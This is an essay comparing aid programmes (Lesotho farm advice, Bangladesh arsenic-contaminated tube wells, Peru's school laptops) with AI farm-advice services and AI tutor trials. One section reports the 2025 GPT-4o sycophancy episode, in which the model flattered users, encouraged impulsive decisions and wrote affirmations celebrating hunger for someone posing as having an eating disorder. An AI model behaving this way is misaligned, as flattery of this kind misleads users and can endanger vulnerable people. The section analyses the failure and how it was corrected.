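The newest services range from an app with millions of downloads to one still in development. *Kenyan agritech wins US$50,000 Innovate Africa grant* (Okafor, 2026) describes a Kenyan system that uses cameras to monitor fields. *Lesotho Developing AI Chatbot to Advise Farmers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports the government's plan for a chatbot in Lesotho, the country Ferguson studied.

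| Service | How it reaches farmers | Stage in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MahaVISTAAR-AI, Maharashtra | Voice or text on a smartphone | Over 3 million downloads | World Bank |
| KATHIR, Kerala | Smartphone alerts, advice and photo diagnosis | Not yet fully rolled out; holds data on over 3 million farmers | World Bank |
| Shennong Zao, Kenya | Smartphone app in Swahili and English, with voice input | Released around September | Qian |
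| Farmer Lifeline, Kenya | Solar-powered cameras that trigger text messages | $50,000 grant for a six-month rollout | Okafor |
| Government chatbot, Lesotho | Chatbot | In development, October | Whitehead |

These figures are weak evidence that farmers benefit. Someone who downloads an app may open it only once, and the 3 million farmers in KATHIR's records are not necessarily users. The most optimistic estimates are a funder's expectations, not measured results. Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation, which supported the Kenyan app, told Qian that AI could raise productivity by 15 percent and incomes by up to 25 percent, or about $160 to $170 a season for an African farmer.

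Many of the poorest farmers can't use a smartphone app. Collis said that in some places where his team works, about 60 percent of the farming population have basic phones and can't afford a smartphone or a data plan. Text messages, like those Farmer Lifeline sends, can reach these people, though they allow less conversation.

Qian also asked Collis whether the designers of such tools might be imagining what farmers need instead of listening to them. He answered with a story about women beekeepers in the Indian state of Bihar. They took a little while to work out the app's microphone button, and ten minutes later they were competing to ask questions. The story shows that the women could use the app and were curious about it, but not that a lack of information kept them poor.

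KATHIR also shows how Ferguson's argument about the state could apply to AI. Besides advising farmers, it helps Kerala's government identify them, map their crops, count their coconut trees and estimate their yields. Officials intend to use this information to direct subsidies and disaster relief, which could be valuable. But the government would get the information even if the advice were useless, so officials could have reason to keep the system whether or not farmers liked it.

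In Lesotho, farm advice may be more useful now than it was in 1975, because mining no longer provides as many jobs. Some young men now make a living by buying sheep and walking them overnight into South Africa, where sheep sell for about twice the local price. Hoag met one of these men, Thapelo, who had looked for work in South Africa without success. Thapelo already knew the price and the route, but neither he nor his sheep had the papers to cross the border legally, and armed robbers attack herders on the way. A chatbot could give him accurate market prices every morning, but they would not help with either problem.

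### When information does help

Advice can help farmers even when no money comes with it. In *Realizing the potential of digital development* (2019), Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined the results of trials in India and sub-Saharan Africa that sent farming advice to mobile phones. On average, the advice raised yields by 4 percent and the odds that farmers used recommended inputs, such as fertiliser, by 22 percent. If 20 percent of farmers would have used an input without the advice, about 23 percent would use it with the advice. These gains are modest, but a text message costs almost nothing to send.

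Weather forecasts can matter more because farmers can't know from experience when this year's rain will come. Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested forecasts of the start of the monsoon across 250 Indian villages in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024). Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land and cut some of their spending. Those who received good news spent more on inputs. Both groups had enough control over their land and money to act on what they learned.

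The way advice reaches people matters too. Digital Green, a nonprofit, shows farmers videos of other farmers at work. Pethe reports that this costs about $3.50 for each farmer who changes a practice, compared with about $35 for conventional advice.

The value of better farming advice depends on how much of a family's income comes from crops. A 4 percent larger harvest is a useful gain for a household that depends entirely on its crops, but it would have added about a quarter of one percent to the income of the average rural household in Lesotho in the 1970s.

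### How a service could notice

An AI service can contact its users again, so it could find out fairly cheaply whether they lack knowledge or something else. Suppose it advises 1,000 farmers to spray against armyworm and calls them two weeks later. It finds that 900 can name the pest and the treatment, but only 200 have sprayed, and 550 say they couldn't afford to. A cheaper remedy could help those 550, while clearer explanations could help at most the 100 who did not understand.

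The follow-up has to allow for answers the designers did not expect. If the only categories are "resolved" and "needs a better explanation", the service will record a farmer who cannot afford the spray as needing a better explanation, much as officials in Thaba-Tseka recorded objections to new breeds. Farmers may also say they lack money in the hope of receiving some. The operator could check by offering vouchers for the spray to some of them, chosen at random, and seeing whether they use the spray.

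Before giving advice, the service could ask what a household lives on and what it worries about most. Its operator should also read questions that look off-topic. If villagers around Thaba-Tseka had been able to call a farming chatbot, many might have asked about mine contracts and border rules. Deleting those questions as irrelevant would have thrown away the best evidence about what people needed. People without suitable phones would still be missing from the records. IFPRI's *Listening at scale* (2026) points to local radio as another way to learn about farmers' concerns.

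Somebody must then be able to act on the answers. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (2014), by Lorenzo Casaburi and colleagues, describes a Kenyan sugar company that let some of its contract farmers report late fertiliser deliveries by phone. Delays fell by about a fifth. The company needed this information more than the farmers, who already knew they needed fertiliser.

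## Bangladesh's tube wells: a harm nobody tested for

Unlike the planners in Lesotho, who misunderstood what people needed, donors in Bangladesh identified an urgent need for cleaner drinking water. They offered tube wells, narrow pipes sunk into the ground with a hand pump on top, and millions of families were glad to adopt them. The well water contained far fewer germs than the ponds people had been drinking from. In much of the country it also contained arsenic, and for about twenty years nobody tested for it.

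### Why families wanted a well

In the 1970s, diarrhoea killed up to 36 of every 1,000 babies born in Bangladesh, about a quarter of all infant deaths, according to *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh*. This was mainly because floods, crowding and poor sanitation filled ponds and rivers with human waste. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, began paying for wells soon after independence in 1971 and eventually funded up to a million.

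Families then paid for many of the wells themselves. Atkins, Hassan and Dunn explain in *Toxic torts* that people wanted wells for convenience and status, and that about 90 percent of wells are privately owned. By the end of the 1990s there were some 8.6 million shallow wells, and at least 94 percent of rural people had stopped drinking surface water, according to Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019) in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*.

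Infant mortality fell from 151 per 1,000 births in 1960 to 83 in 1996. The wells probably contributed, but so did better nutrition, better hygiene and, above all, the cheap rehydration salts that keep children with diarrhoea alive.

In 1983, scientists recognised arsenic in the groundwater of West Bengal, just across the border in India. *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years* recounts that Bangladeshi engineers found it in four wells in the village of Chamagram in 1993, and that doctors identified the first eight patients in the same area in 1994. In 2000, Smith, Lingas and Rahman called the contamination the largest mass poisoning of a population in history and estimated that 35 to 77 million of Bangladesh's 125 million people were at risk. *Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma* reports that a national survey published in 2001 found 35 million people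 drinking water above the country's limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, and 57 million above the World Health Organization's stricter limit of 10.

The number of deaths is less certain, because arsenic can take decades to cause cancer or heart disease, and both have other causes. Researchers have followed about 12,000 adults in the district of Araihazar since 2000. UChicago Medicine's *Deadly effect of arsenic in drinking water measured in massive study* (2010) reports that the researchers attributed more than 20 percent of the deaths in this group to arsenic. Buchmann and colleagues think this estimate is too high. The safe wells in Araihazar happened to be concentrated in richer villages, where households owned 42 percent more, so poverty may explain some of the deaths.

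A later analysis of the same group partly answers this objection by looking at how each person's exposure changed. People whose arsenic levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose levels stayed high, according to NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025). Those who found safer water may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, but so large a gap would be hard to explain if arsenic did little harm. Undark cites an estimate of up to 43,000 deaths a year from arsenic nationwide.

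### How success made the harm larger

According to Atkins and colleagues, UNICEF usually defends itself by saying that standard groundwater tests did not include arsenic, and that nobody had found it before in geological formations like Bangladesh's. The second claim is hard to accept for the years after 1983, because by then arsenic had been found in West Bengal, which has similar terrain. People kept installing wells for another decade without testing for arsenic.

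The longer such a mistake lasts, the faster the harm builds up. Suppose a programme installs 400,000 wells a year and a quarter of them contain arsenic. If somebody discovers this after five years, the contaminated wells will have been in use for a combined 1.25 million years. If it takes twenty years, the total is 20 million. Waiting four times as long causes sixteen times as much exposure because the number of bad wells keeps growing, and the more popular the wells are, the more people they poison.

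Relying on one design adds a different risk, which is that every region can fail at once. If ten regions each use a different source of water, and each source has a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault, one region will suffer on average. If all ten use the same source, the average is still one region, but there is a 10 percent chance that all ten suffer together. The fault is also harder to notice, because there is no healthier region to compare them with.

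Bangladesh was somewhat different, because wells of the same design produced very different water. An estimated 88 percent of contaminated wells were within 100 metres of an uncontaminated one. But the wells were alike in that nobody had tested them for arsenic. Families could not tell the safe wells from the contaminated ones, because arsenic has no colour, taste or smell.

A well that spread cholera would have made people ill within days, and they might have stopped using it. But arsenic causes visible marks on the skin in only a minority of cases. Officials usually measured progress by the share of rural people with access to water free of bacteria, which reached about 97 percent. Every new well raised that figure, whether or not its water contained arsenic.

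### The survey that left out arsenic

In 1992, the British Geological Survey reported on groundwater in part of Bangladesh. Its scientists had tested for 31 trace elements, but not for arsenic. Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter who lived in the area and had painful lumps on his hands and feet, sued the survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council, in a test case for 512 people. He argued that competent scientists would have known the water might contain arsenic, and should at least have made clear that the report did not show whether it was fit to drink.

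The surveyors had not built the wells, but the other possible defendants were harder to sue. UNICEF has legal immunity as part of the United Nations, and Bangladesh's government, which had itself promoted the wells, showed little interest in taking legal action against anyone.

English law required Sutradhar to show that the surveyors owed him a duty of care. That duty depends partly on "proximity", a sufficiently close relationship between the two sides. They need not have met, since a food manufacturer can owe a duty to a customer it knows nothing about. A High Court judge let the case go to trial in 2003, but the Court of Appeal stopped it by two votes to one. The dissenting judge gave weight to evidence that Bangladesh's government relied heavily on foreign organisations for data. He thought the surveyors should arguably have had the people who drank the water in mind when deciding what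 to test for.

In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the claim was hopeless. According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations website on environmental law, the court reasoned that the surveyors had no connection with the drinking-water programme and that nobody had asked them to find out whether the water was safe. Their report also listed the elements they had tested for and did not mention arsenic, so no reader could suppose they had tested for it. One of the judges in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* added that it would be very difficult to show negligence in failing to question "the current orthodoxy that it was unnecessary to test for arsenic".

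Courts often judge whether someone was careful by what other competent people were doing at the time. So the more members of a profession share a mistaken assumption, the harder it is for the people it harms to hold any one of them responsible.

Under the ruling, a helper could still be liable to people it hasn't dealt with. An organisation that installed wells and told people to drink from them would have had a much closer connection to the harm. But Atkins and colleagues, who wrote before the Lords ruled, argue that aid's long chain of intermediaries also protects the original helper from legal claims. A farmer who receives AI advice through a ministry might have the same difficulty suing the company that built the model. A subscriber would start from a stronger position because they have a contract with the company.

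A reasonable counterargument is that donors may pay for less research if every survey exposes them to thousands of claims. Atkins and colleagues discuss a possible compromise from the legal scholar Margaret Berger. Organisations would have a duty to investigate risks and publish what they found, and would be liable only if they failed to do so. The British surveyors could have partly met such a duty by adding a sentence saying they had not tested for arsenic.

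Campaigners did better in Bangladesh's own courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court in Dhaka ordered the government to carry out its arsenic policy and meet its legal duty to provide safe water. Nobody received compensation, but the order applied to the government, which could do something about the wells.

### When the correction caused harm

In 1999 the government and its donors began testing about five million wells. Testers painted 1.4 million of them red, for unsafe, and 3.5 million green. Even people who could not read understood the warning, and about a fifth of the population switched to another source of water. Some went back to ponds, and others went to deep wells, which reach below the arsenic but cost about $800, four times as much as a shallow well.

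Mead (2004), in *Risky Trade-offs*, reported that epidemiologists had warned that moving people away from household wells could considerably increase diarrhoea. Pond water may be full of germs, and water from a distant well can pick them up from hands and cups while it is stored in the house. Field, Glennerster and Hussam (2011) were the first to investigate whether the campaign had caused deaths, in an early version of the study that Buchmann and colleagues published in 2019.

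The study used data on 12,277 children in Barisal, a district where contamination was severe and nearly everyone stopped drinking from bad wells. Arsenic varies unpredictably over short distances, so it was largely a matter of luck whether a family's well contained it. This let the researchers compare neighbours in the same village, before and after the campaign.

In the simplest version of the estimate, the share of children who died before the age of five fell by 5.8 percentage points in households with safe wells but by only 1.1 points in households with contaminated wells. The difference, 4.7 points, is the estimated harm from switching. Adjusting for factors such as income and parents' education raises it to 5.2 points, or 46 percent of the normal death rate. The harm is measured against how these families would have done if they had kept pace with their neighbours, not against their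 own past.

The true figure is plausibly between 1.4 and 8.9 points, and the result for deaths in the first year of life alone is too uncertain to rule out zero effect. Two other checks support the finding. The increase was large for families with no deep well within 400 metres and disappeared for families with several. Among families who received the same warning, those with extremely high arsenic levels did no worse than those with moderately high levels, as expected if the harm came from switching wells rather than from the arsenic.

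Buchmann and colleagues also found no sign that arsenic had shortened adults' lives, and suggested that families without a clean alternative might do better to keep using their shallow wells, at least for young children. This part of their argument is weaker because they had ages at death from only 53 percent of households and their data ended in 2010. The Araihazar researchers followed people until 2022 and found large benefits from reducing exposure. Arsenic may also harm the young. *Spatial patterns of fetal loss and infant death in an arsenic-affected area* found more of both where arsenic levels were higher, though it calls this only a possible link.

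The most direct challenge comes from *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh* (Goel, Ziade and colleagues, 2026). Health workers in Matlab, another badly affected area, made more than 84,000 visits to households with young children in 2018 and 2019. They asked which kind of well each family used and whether a child had had diarrhoea in the previous two days. After adjusting for wealth, season and other differences, households using deep wells were 17 percent less likely to report a case than those using shallow ones. Even families who walked to a deep well outside their compound were no more likely to report a case than those with a shallow well at home.

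Goel and colleagues measured illness, not deaths, and compared people using two kinds of well almost two decades after the campaign, when few would have been returning to ponds. Distance probably explains much of the disagreement. An earlier study found that people in Matlab walked an average of about 63 metres to a deep well. Many families in Barisal had to go much further. If so, painting a well red was dangerous mainly where nobody had first provided clean water nearby.

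### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it wrote.

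OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the scores that already guided the model's training, such as those for accuracy and safety. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

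A small change in how scores are weighted can make a model noticeably more flattering, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone wants to quit their job tonight, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer gets 8 out of 10 on the main score and 5 from users, while the flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the main score counts for 70 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. At 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will make the model more likely to flatter people.

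Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

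User feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear within two days of the full release. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users seemed to like the result, and to give more weight to what expert testers noticed. These changes are sensible, but testing for sycophancy, like testing groundwater for arsenic, protects people only from a fault that somebody has already found. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that some problems would show up only in real use.

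### How the two failures compare

Well owners and ChatGPT users both liked what they were given, and those helping them took this as a good sign. The two cases are very different in most other ways. The figure for ChatGPT's users comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The figure for 2012–13 comes from *Groundwater arsenic and education attainment in Bangladesh*.

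| | Tube wells | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| People within reach of the fault | 35–77 million at risk | About 500 million weekly users |
| Time until discovery | About 21 years | About 3 days |
| Time to correct it | 20 million still above the national limit in 2012–13 | About a day once the rollback began |
| Known harm | Cancer, heart disease and many early deaths | Flattery and some dangerous encouragement; total harm unknown |
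| What people went back to | Often ponds or distant wells | The previous version of the model |

OpenAI found its mistake quickly because the fault was visible in the answers and hundreds of millions of people were reading them. It could correct the mistake quickly because it controlled the model and had kept a better version. Uniform design helped here because one change fixed the problem for everyone, whereas in Bangladesh each family had to find other water.

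Restoring the old model did not undo what people had done on the new one's advice. Someone who stopped taking a medicine or left a job that weekend would still face the consequences. But a few days of bad advice, even to many people, does far less harm than decades of poisoned water.

An AI fault would be more like arsenic if users enjoyed it but could not see it, and if it took years to affect them. For example, an assistant might gradually make people worse at judging advice for themselves. Neither ratings nor a brief trial would reveal this. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

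Buchmann and colleagues could detect the deaths caused by switching wells only because neighbours had, by chance, received different advice. A company that updates an AI system for everyone on the same day has no such comparison group. It could create one by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the older version for a year or more, with their consent, and then comparing how the two groups were doing.

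## Laptops for schoolchildren in Peru and the new trials of AI tutors

Peru's government gave laptops to rural primary schools in 2009 and chose the schools by lottery, so researchers had a comparison group by design, where Bangladesh had one only by chance. The laptops did not improve pupils' mathematics or reading. Schools are now trying AI tutors, which are chatbots that help with schoolwork. Some trials published in 2026 found large gains, while others found small gains or harm.

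### One Laptop per Child

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced One Laptop per Child in 2005. The project drew on the ideas of Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who thought children learn best by making things, such as computer programs, with little direct teaching. Its foundation wanted every child aged 6 to 12 to own a cheap, sturdy laptop that could connect to other children's. It expected the children to explore and collaborate, but told schools little about how to use the laptops in lessons.

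The laptops were meant to cost $100 each, but governments ended up paying about $200, at a time when low-income countries spent about $48 a year on each primary pupil. Nicholas Negroponte, who led the project, compared the laptop to electricity, which nobody would insist on testing against a control group. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reported the first large randomized trial. By then, governments had distributed more than two million laptops in 36 countries. Peru had the most, with 902,000, which would have cost about $180 million at $200 each.

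The PlayPump, a children's roundabout that pumped water as it turned, also appealed to donors before anyone had shown that it suited its users. In 2006 the US government and private foundations announced $16.4 million to install PlayPumps in Africa. Andrew Chambers calculated in the *Guardian* in 2009 that children would have to play for 27 hours a day to supply as many people as the promoters had promised. When no children were playing, adults who wanted water had to push it themselves.

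### What the laptops changed

In Peru, a lottery selected schools to receive laptops. Cristia and colleagues compared 209 selected schools with 110 that were not selected. After about 15 months, the laptops had reached the pupils.

| | Laptop schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per pupil | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Pupils who used a computer at school in the past week | 82% | 26% |
| Pupils who used one at home in the past week | 42% | 4% |

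Test scores in mathematics and language hardly differed between pupils with and without laptops. The estimated effect was 0.003 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' results are spread. The trial was large enough to rule out an average gain of more than about 0.11 SD. Pupils with laptops did not attend school more often, spend more time on homework or read more, even though each laptop held about 200 books and most families owned five or fewer.

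The one encouraging result was that pupils in the laptop schools did somewhat better on three tests of general cognitive skills, which involved completing patterns, listing words and matching symbols to numbers. The average gain was 0.11 standard deviations, or about five months of normal development, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A second study did not clearly reproduce the gain. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) followed 531 other schools from the same lottery. Tests of pupils in 140 of these schools in 2013 found no significant effect on general cognitive skills. Pupils had become much better at using this particular laptop, slightly better at using ordinary computers, and no better at using the internet.

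Cueto and colleagues also used government records up to 2019 to follow pupils through school and into university. The later version of their study, *Laptops in the Long Run*, reports no significant effect on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school, on their secondary school results, or on whether they went to university. There was some evidence that the laptops slightly slowed pupils' progress through school. In the 2024 draft, the share moving up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower than the 87 percent in comparison schools.

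In 2011 the government began giving some laptops to the other schools too, which weakened the comparison over time. By 2019 those schools had about 0.4 laptops per pupil. But the gap in laptops between the two groups remained large, so these extra laptops are unlikely to have hidden a major benefit.

### Why the laptops did not raise scores

The government chose 39 programs for the laptops, none designed to teach the mathematics and language that pupils were studying. Records from the laptops show that pupils mostly opened general programs, such as the word processor, web browser and calculator, along with games, music and sound or video recorders. A child could therefore use the laptop every day without practising anything on the test.

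Teachers had little help fitting the laptops into their lessons. About 70 percent of those in the laptop schools had attended a 40-hour course, but they had no clear instructions about which activities to use for which lessons. In the 2013 survey, teachers in other schools used computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and those in laptop schools used them for only 0.8 hours more. The government had treated a shortage of computers as the main obstacle to learning, much as the planners in Thaba-Tseka blamed poverty mainly on a lack of good seed and cattle markets.

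More training of the same kind might not have helped. Cristia and colleagues found no sign that pupils whose teachers had taken the course learned more. The course taught teachers to use the laptop, and may have done little to change how they taught fractions or reading.

Hardly any of the schools had internet access, which the project's founders considered essential. Cristia and colleagues doubted that it would have made much difference, based on the few studies available at the time. But Cueto and colleagues cite later research on Peruvian schools that got connected, where second-grade scores were 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations higher after five years. So internet access might have helped, though slowly.

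Pupils could also have used the laptops more at home. Some head teachers kept them at school because the government would not replace lost or badly damaged ones, and some parents feared having to pay for them. Only 0.3 percent of the laptops were stolen. But Cristia and colleagues estimate that test scores would have been unlikely to rise substantially even if every child had taken a laptop home.

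### Lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone

Unlike Peru's laptops, an AI tutor can respond to a particular pupil's mistake. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of the company's Gemini chatbot in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils. A lottery assigned half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The researchers set Gemini to a mode called Guided Learning, which asks questions and gives hints instead of simply supplying answers.

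Teachers planned these lessons and wrote the first questions for pupils to type. They introduced the topic at the start of the lesson. Pupils then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, with one typing and the other taking notes. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned. An average class used Gemini for about 15 hours in total, three more than Google had requested.

On a test that an outside company designed and marked, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher than the others, which is like moving from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google equates this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The equivalent is so long because the comparison implies that pupils in those countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a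 year.

Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below average gained about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges that this would widen the gap between pupils, and suspects that weaker pupils had trouble with motivation, reading or using the technology.

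Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2 percent of its messages. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of pupils' questions asking for a solution fell from 25 percent in the first week to 10 percent in the last. Google used one of its own models to classify the messages, so these figures are less independent than the test scores.

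The trial tested a whole way of running a lesson, so it did not measure how much of the gain came from Gemini. The other classes continued with standard lessons, without tablets, paired work on shared devices or specially prepared questions. EducAid, the charity that ran the trial locally, also stationed a monitor in every school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. A ministry that bought only the chatbot might get a result closer to Peru's.

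A World Bank trial in Nigeria used a more ordinary chatbot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot. Teachers supervised the sessions and suggested what to ask. Participants' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to those of pupils whom a lottery had left out. Girls and pupils who started with better results gained the most. Because the other pupils got no after-school lessons, the extra teaching time may explain part of the gain.

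### A tutor that pupils seldom asked for help

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that gave pupils much longer access to an AI tutor. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already had short remedial sessions every day. In each school, a lottery selected one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and was designed to coach pupils without giving them the answer.

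Over two school years, the programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. This average includes pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. For pupils who stayed the whole second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The figure is probably too high if pupils who left the sessions kept some of the benefit, because the calculation attributes the entire gain to those who remained.

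The AI tutor may have contributed very little to either figure. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, which is within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 SD that an earlier study found for Khan Academy without the tutor. Many pupils in the comparison grades were also using mathematics software, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the AI.

Almost all pupils (96 percent) tried Khanmigo at least once. But the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the sessions where they got something wrong. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages that pupils sent during exercises.

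| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Something minimal, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that most students don't use the chatbot as a tutor. To ask for help, pupils must notice that they are confused and put the confusion into words, which is hard for those who are already behind. Making the chatbot easier to reach may not be enough. When Khan Academy began opening it automatically in January 2026, the share of sessions in which pupils wrote to it did not detectably change.

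Another approach is to make the tutor part of the exercise. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in the same district. The most encouraging results came from combining the AI with a requirement to master each exercise before moving on. The gains on a later test were only marginally significant, so the idea is promising but needs a larger trial.

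The Tennessee programme was still good value. It cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive tutoring by a person often costs several thousand dollars. A school could reasonably buy it for the structured practice, even if few pupils ever talk to the AI tutor.

### Two opposite results at universities

Two randomized trials at universities had opposite results. In one, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Jing Liu and colleagues tested an AI tutor built into courses, and students with access to it did worse than those without.

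*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, with technical support. Some built tutors that set practice questions, and others created simulated clients for students to interview. A lottery decided whether each class would get its tool immediately or at least a term later. Students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised exams taken without AI.

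Li and colleagues believe that instructors succeeded because they knew their students and subjects, while earlier trials had imposed a single tool from above. Scott made the same argument for farmers' local knowledge. Li and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because no class received a centrally designed tool for comparison. The instructors had also chosen to take part, and may have been more enthusiastic than most. Li and colleagues left two classes out of their main estimate because the instructors had not properly introduced their tools, although other methods that included those classes gave similar results.

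Sixteen times as many students said the AI had improved their course as said it had made the course worse. Yet their formal course evaluations did not improve, and neither did measures such as attendance and completed homework. A university that judged the tools by those evaluations would have missed the gain in learning.

### How well Peru predicts the new results

The trials in schools differed in more than the technology.

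| | Peru: laptops | Sierra Leone: Gemini | Nigeria: Copilot | Tennessee: Khanmigo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on learning | None in mathematics or language | +0.26 SD in eight weeks | +0.23 SD in six weeks | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Teachers' part | Decided for themselves how to use it | Planned and led each lesson | Supervised and suggested questions | Supervised practice |
| Actual use | Frequent, but mostly for general programs | About 15 hours per class | In scheduled after-school sessions | Typical pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days |
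| Who gained most | No clear difference by earlier results | Stronger pupils | Girls and stronger pupils | No clear difference |
| What the tool did | Offered general software and books | Mostly asked guiding questions | Answered questions that teachers helped to frame | Gave hints and withheld answers |

Anyone who knew about Peru could have predicted that giving pupils a tutor would not be enough to make them use it well. Tennessee is one example, and LA School Report describes another, a Stanford study of an AI tutoring programme in which pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

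Cristia and colleagues recommended combining laptops with a clear teaching method, and later evidence mostly supports them. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had access to Khan Academy. As the title suggests, the gains came from supervising how pupils used it.

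Despite the results in Peru, technology can teach without a teacher. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, and the gain was still there a week later. *StudentBench* (2026) compared human tutors for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, with AI tutors that planned their own lessons, and found that students learned equally well from both. But adults preparing for an exam have already decided to study, which many pupils in Tennessee did not do.

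The Peruvian trial also revealed little about the risk of a tool doing students' work for them, because a laptop with a calculator and a music program cannot write an essay or solve a page of algebra. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students used GPT-4, the model behind an earlier version of ChatGPT. Those with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that only guided students avoided this harm.

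Restrictions can also go too far. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read on their own first. Students with immediate access scored 0.21 SD higher. The two experiments are compatible because this one restricted when students could ask for help, while the other restricted whether the tutor did the exercise for them.

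Peru's results also gave no reason to expect that the strongest pupils would benefit most, because laptops that don't raise anyone's scores can't widen the gap between pupils. The gains in Sierra Leone and Nigeria were uneven, as they were among Kenyan business owners who received AI advice. The strongest don't always benefit most, since Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains among students in the middle. But a ministry that looked only at the average could introduce a tutor that worked and still leave behind the pupils it most wanted to help.

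It is too early to know how long the gains from AI tutors will last. Google tested pupils in Sierra Leone at the end of the programme, and Li and colleagues observed few classes using the new tools for more than one term. Peru's records covered a decade, long enough to check whether laptops had helped pupils finish school or reach university.

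## Participatory development: asking recipients, and what the trials found

Staff of the Thaba-Tseka project dismissed livestock owners' objections to new breeds as a lack of understanding. By the early 1980s, some people working in aid had begun to argue that projects like this failed because nobody had to listen to the recipients. Their remedy was participatory development, in which recipients help choose, run or monitor projects. Donors have since spent tens of billions of dollars on it, and economists have tested it in hundreds of villages. AI companies also consult the people they serve, mostly by asking them to rate answers, and the village trials suggest what such consultation is likely to achieve.

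### From village visits to World Bank programmes

In *Rural Development: Putting the Last First* (1983), the British development researcher Robert Chambers made an influential case for participation. He described "rural development tourism", in which an official or consultant drives out from the capital for a day or two. The visitor stays close to the tarred road, comes in the dry season when people are better fed, sees places that already have a project, and talks mainly to men of some standing. The visitor is therefore least likely to meet the poorest people.

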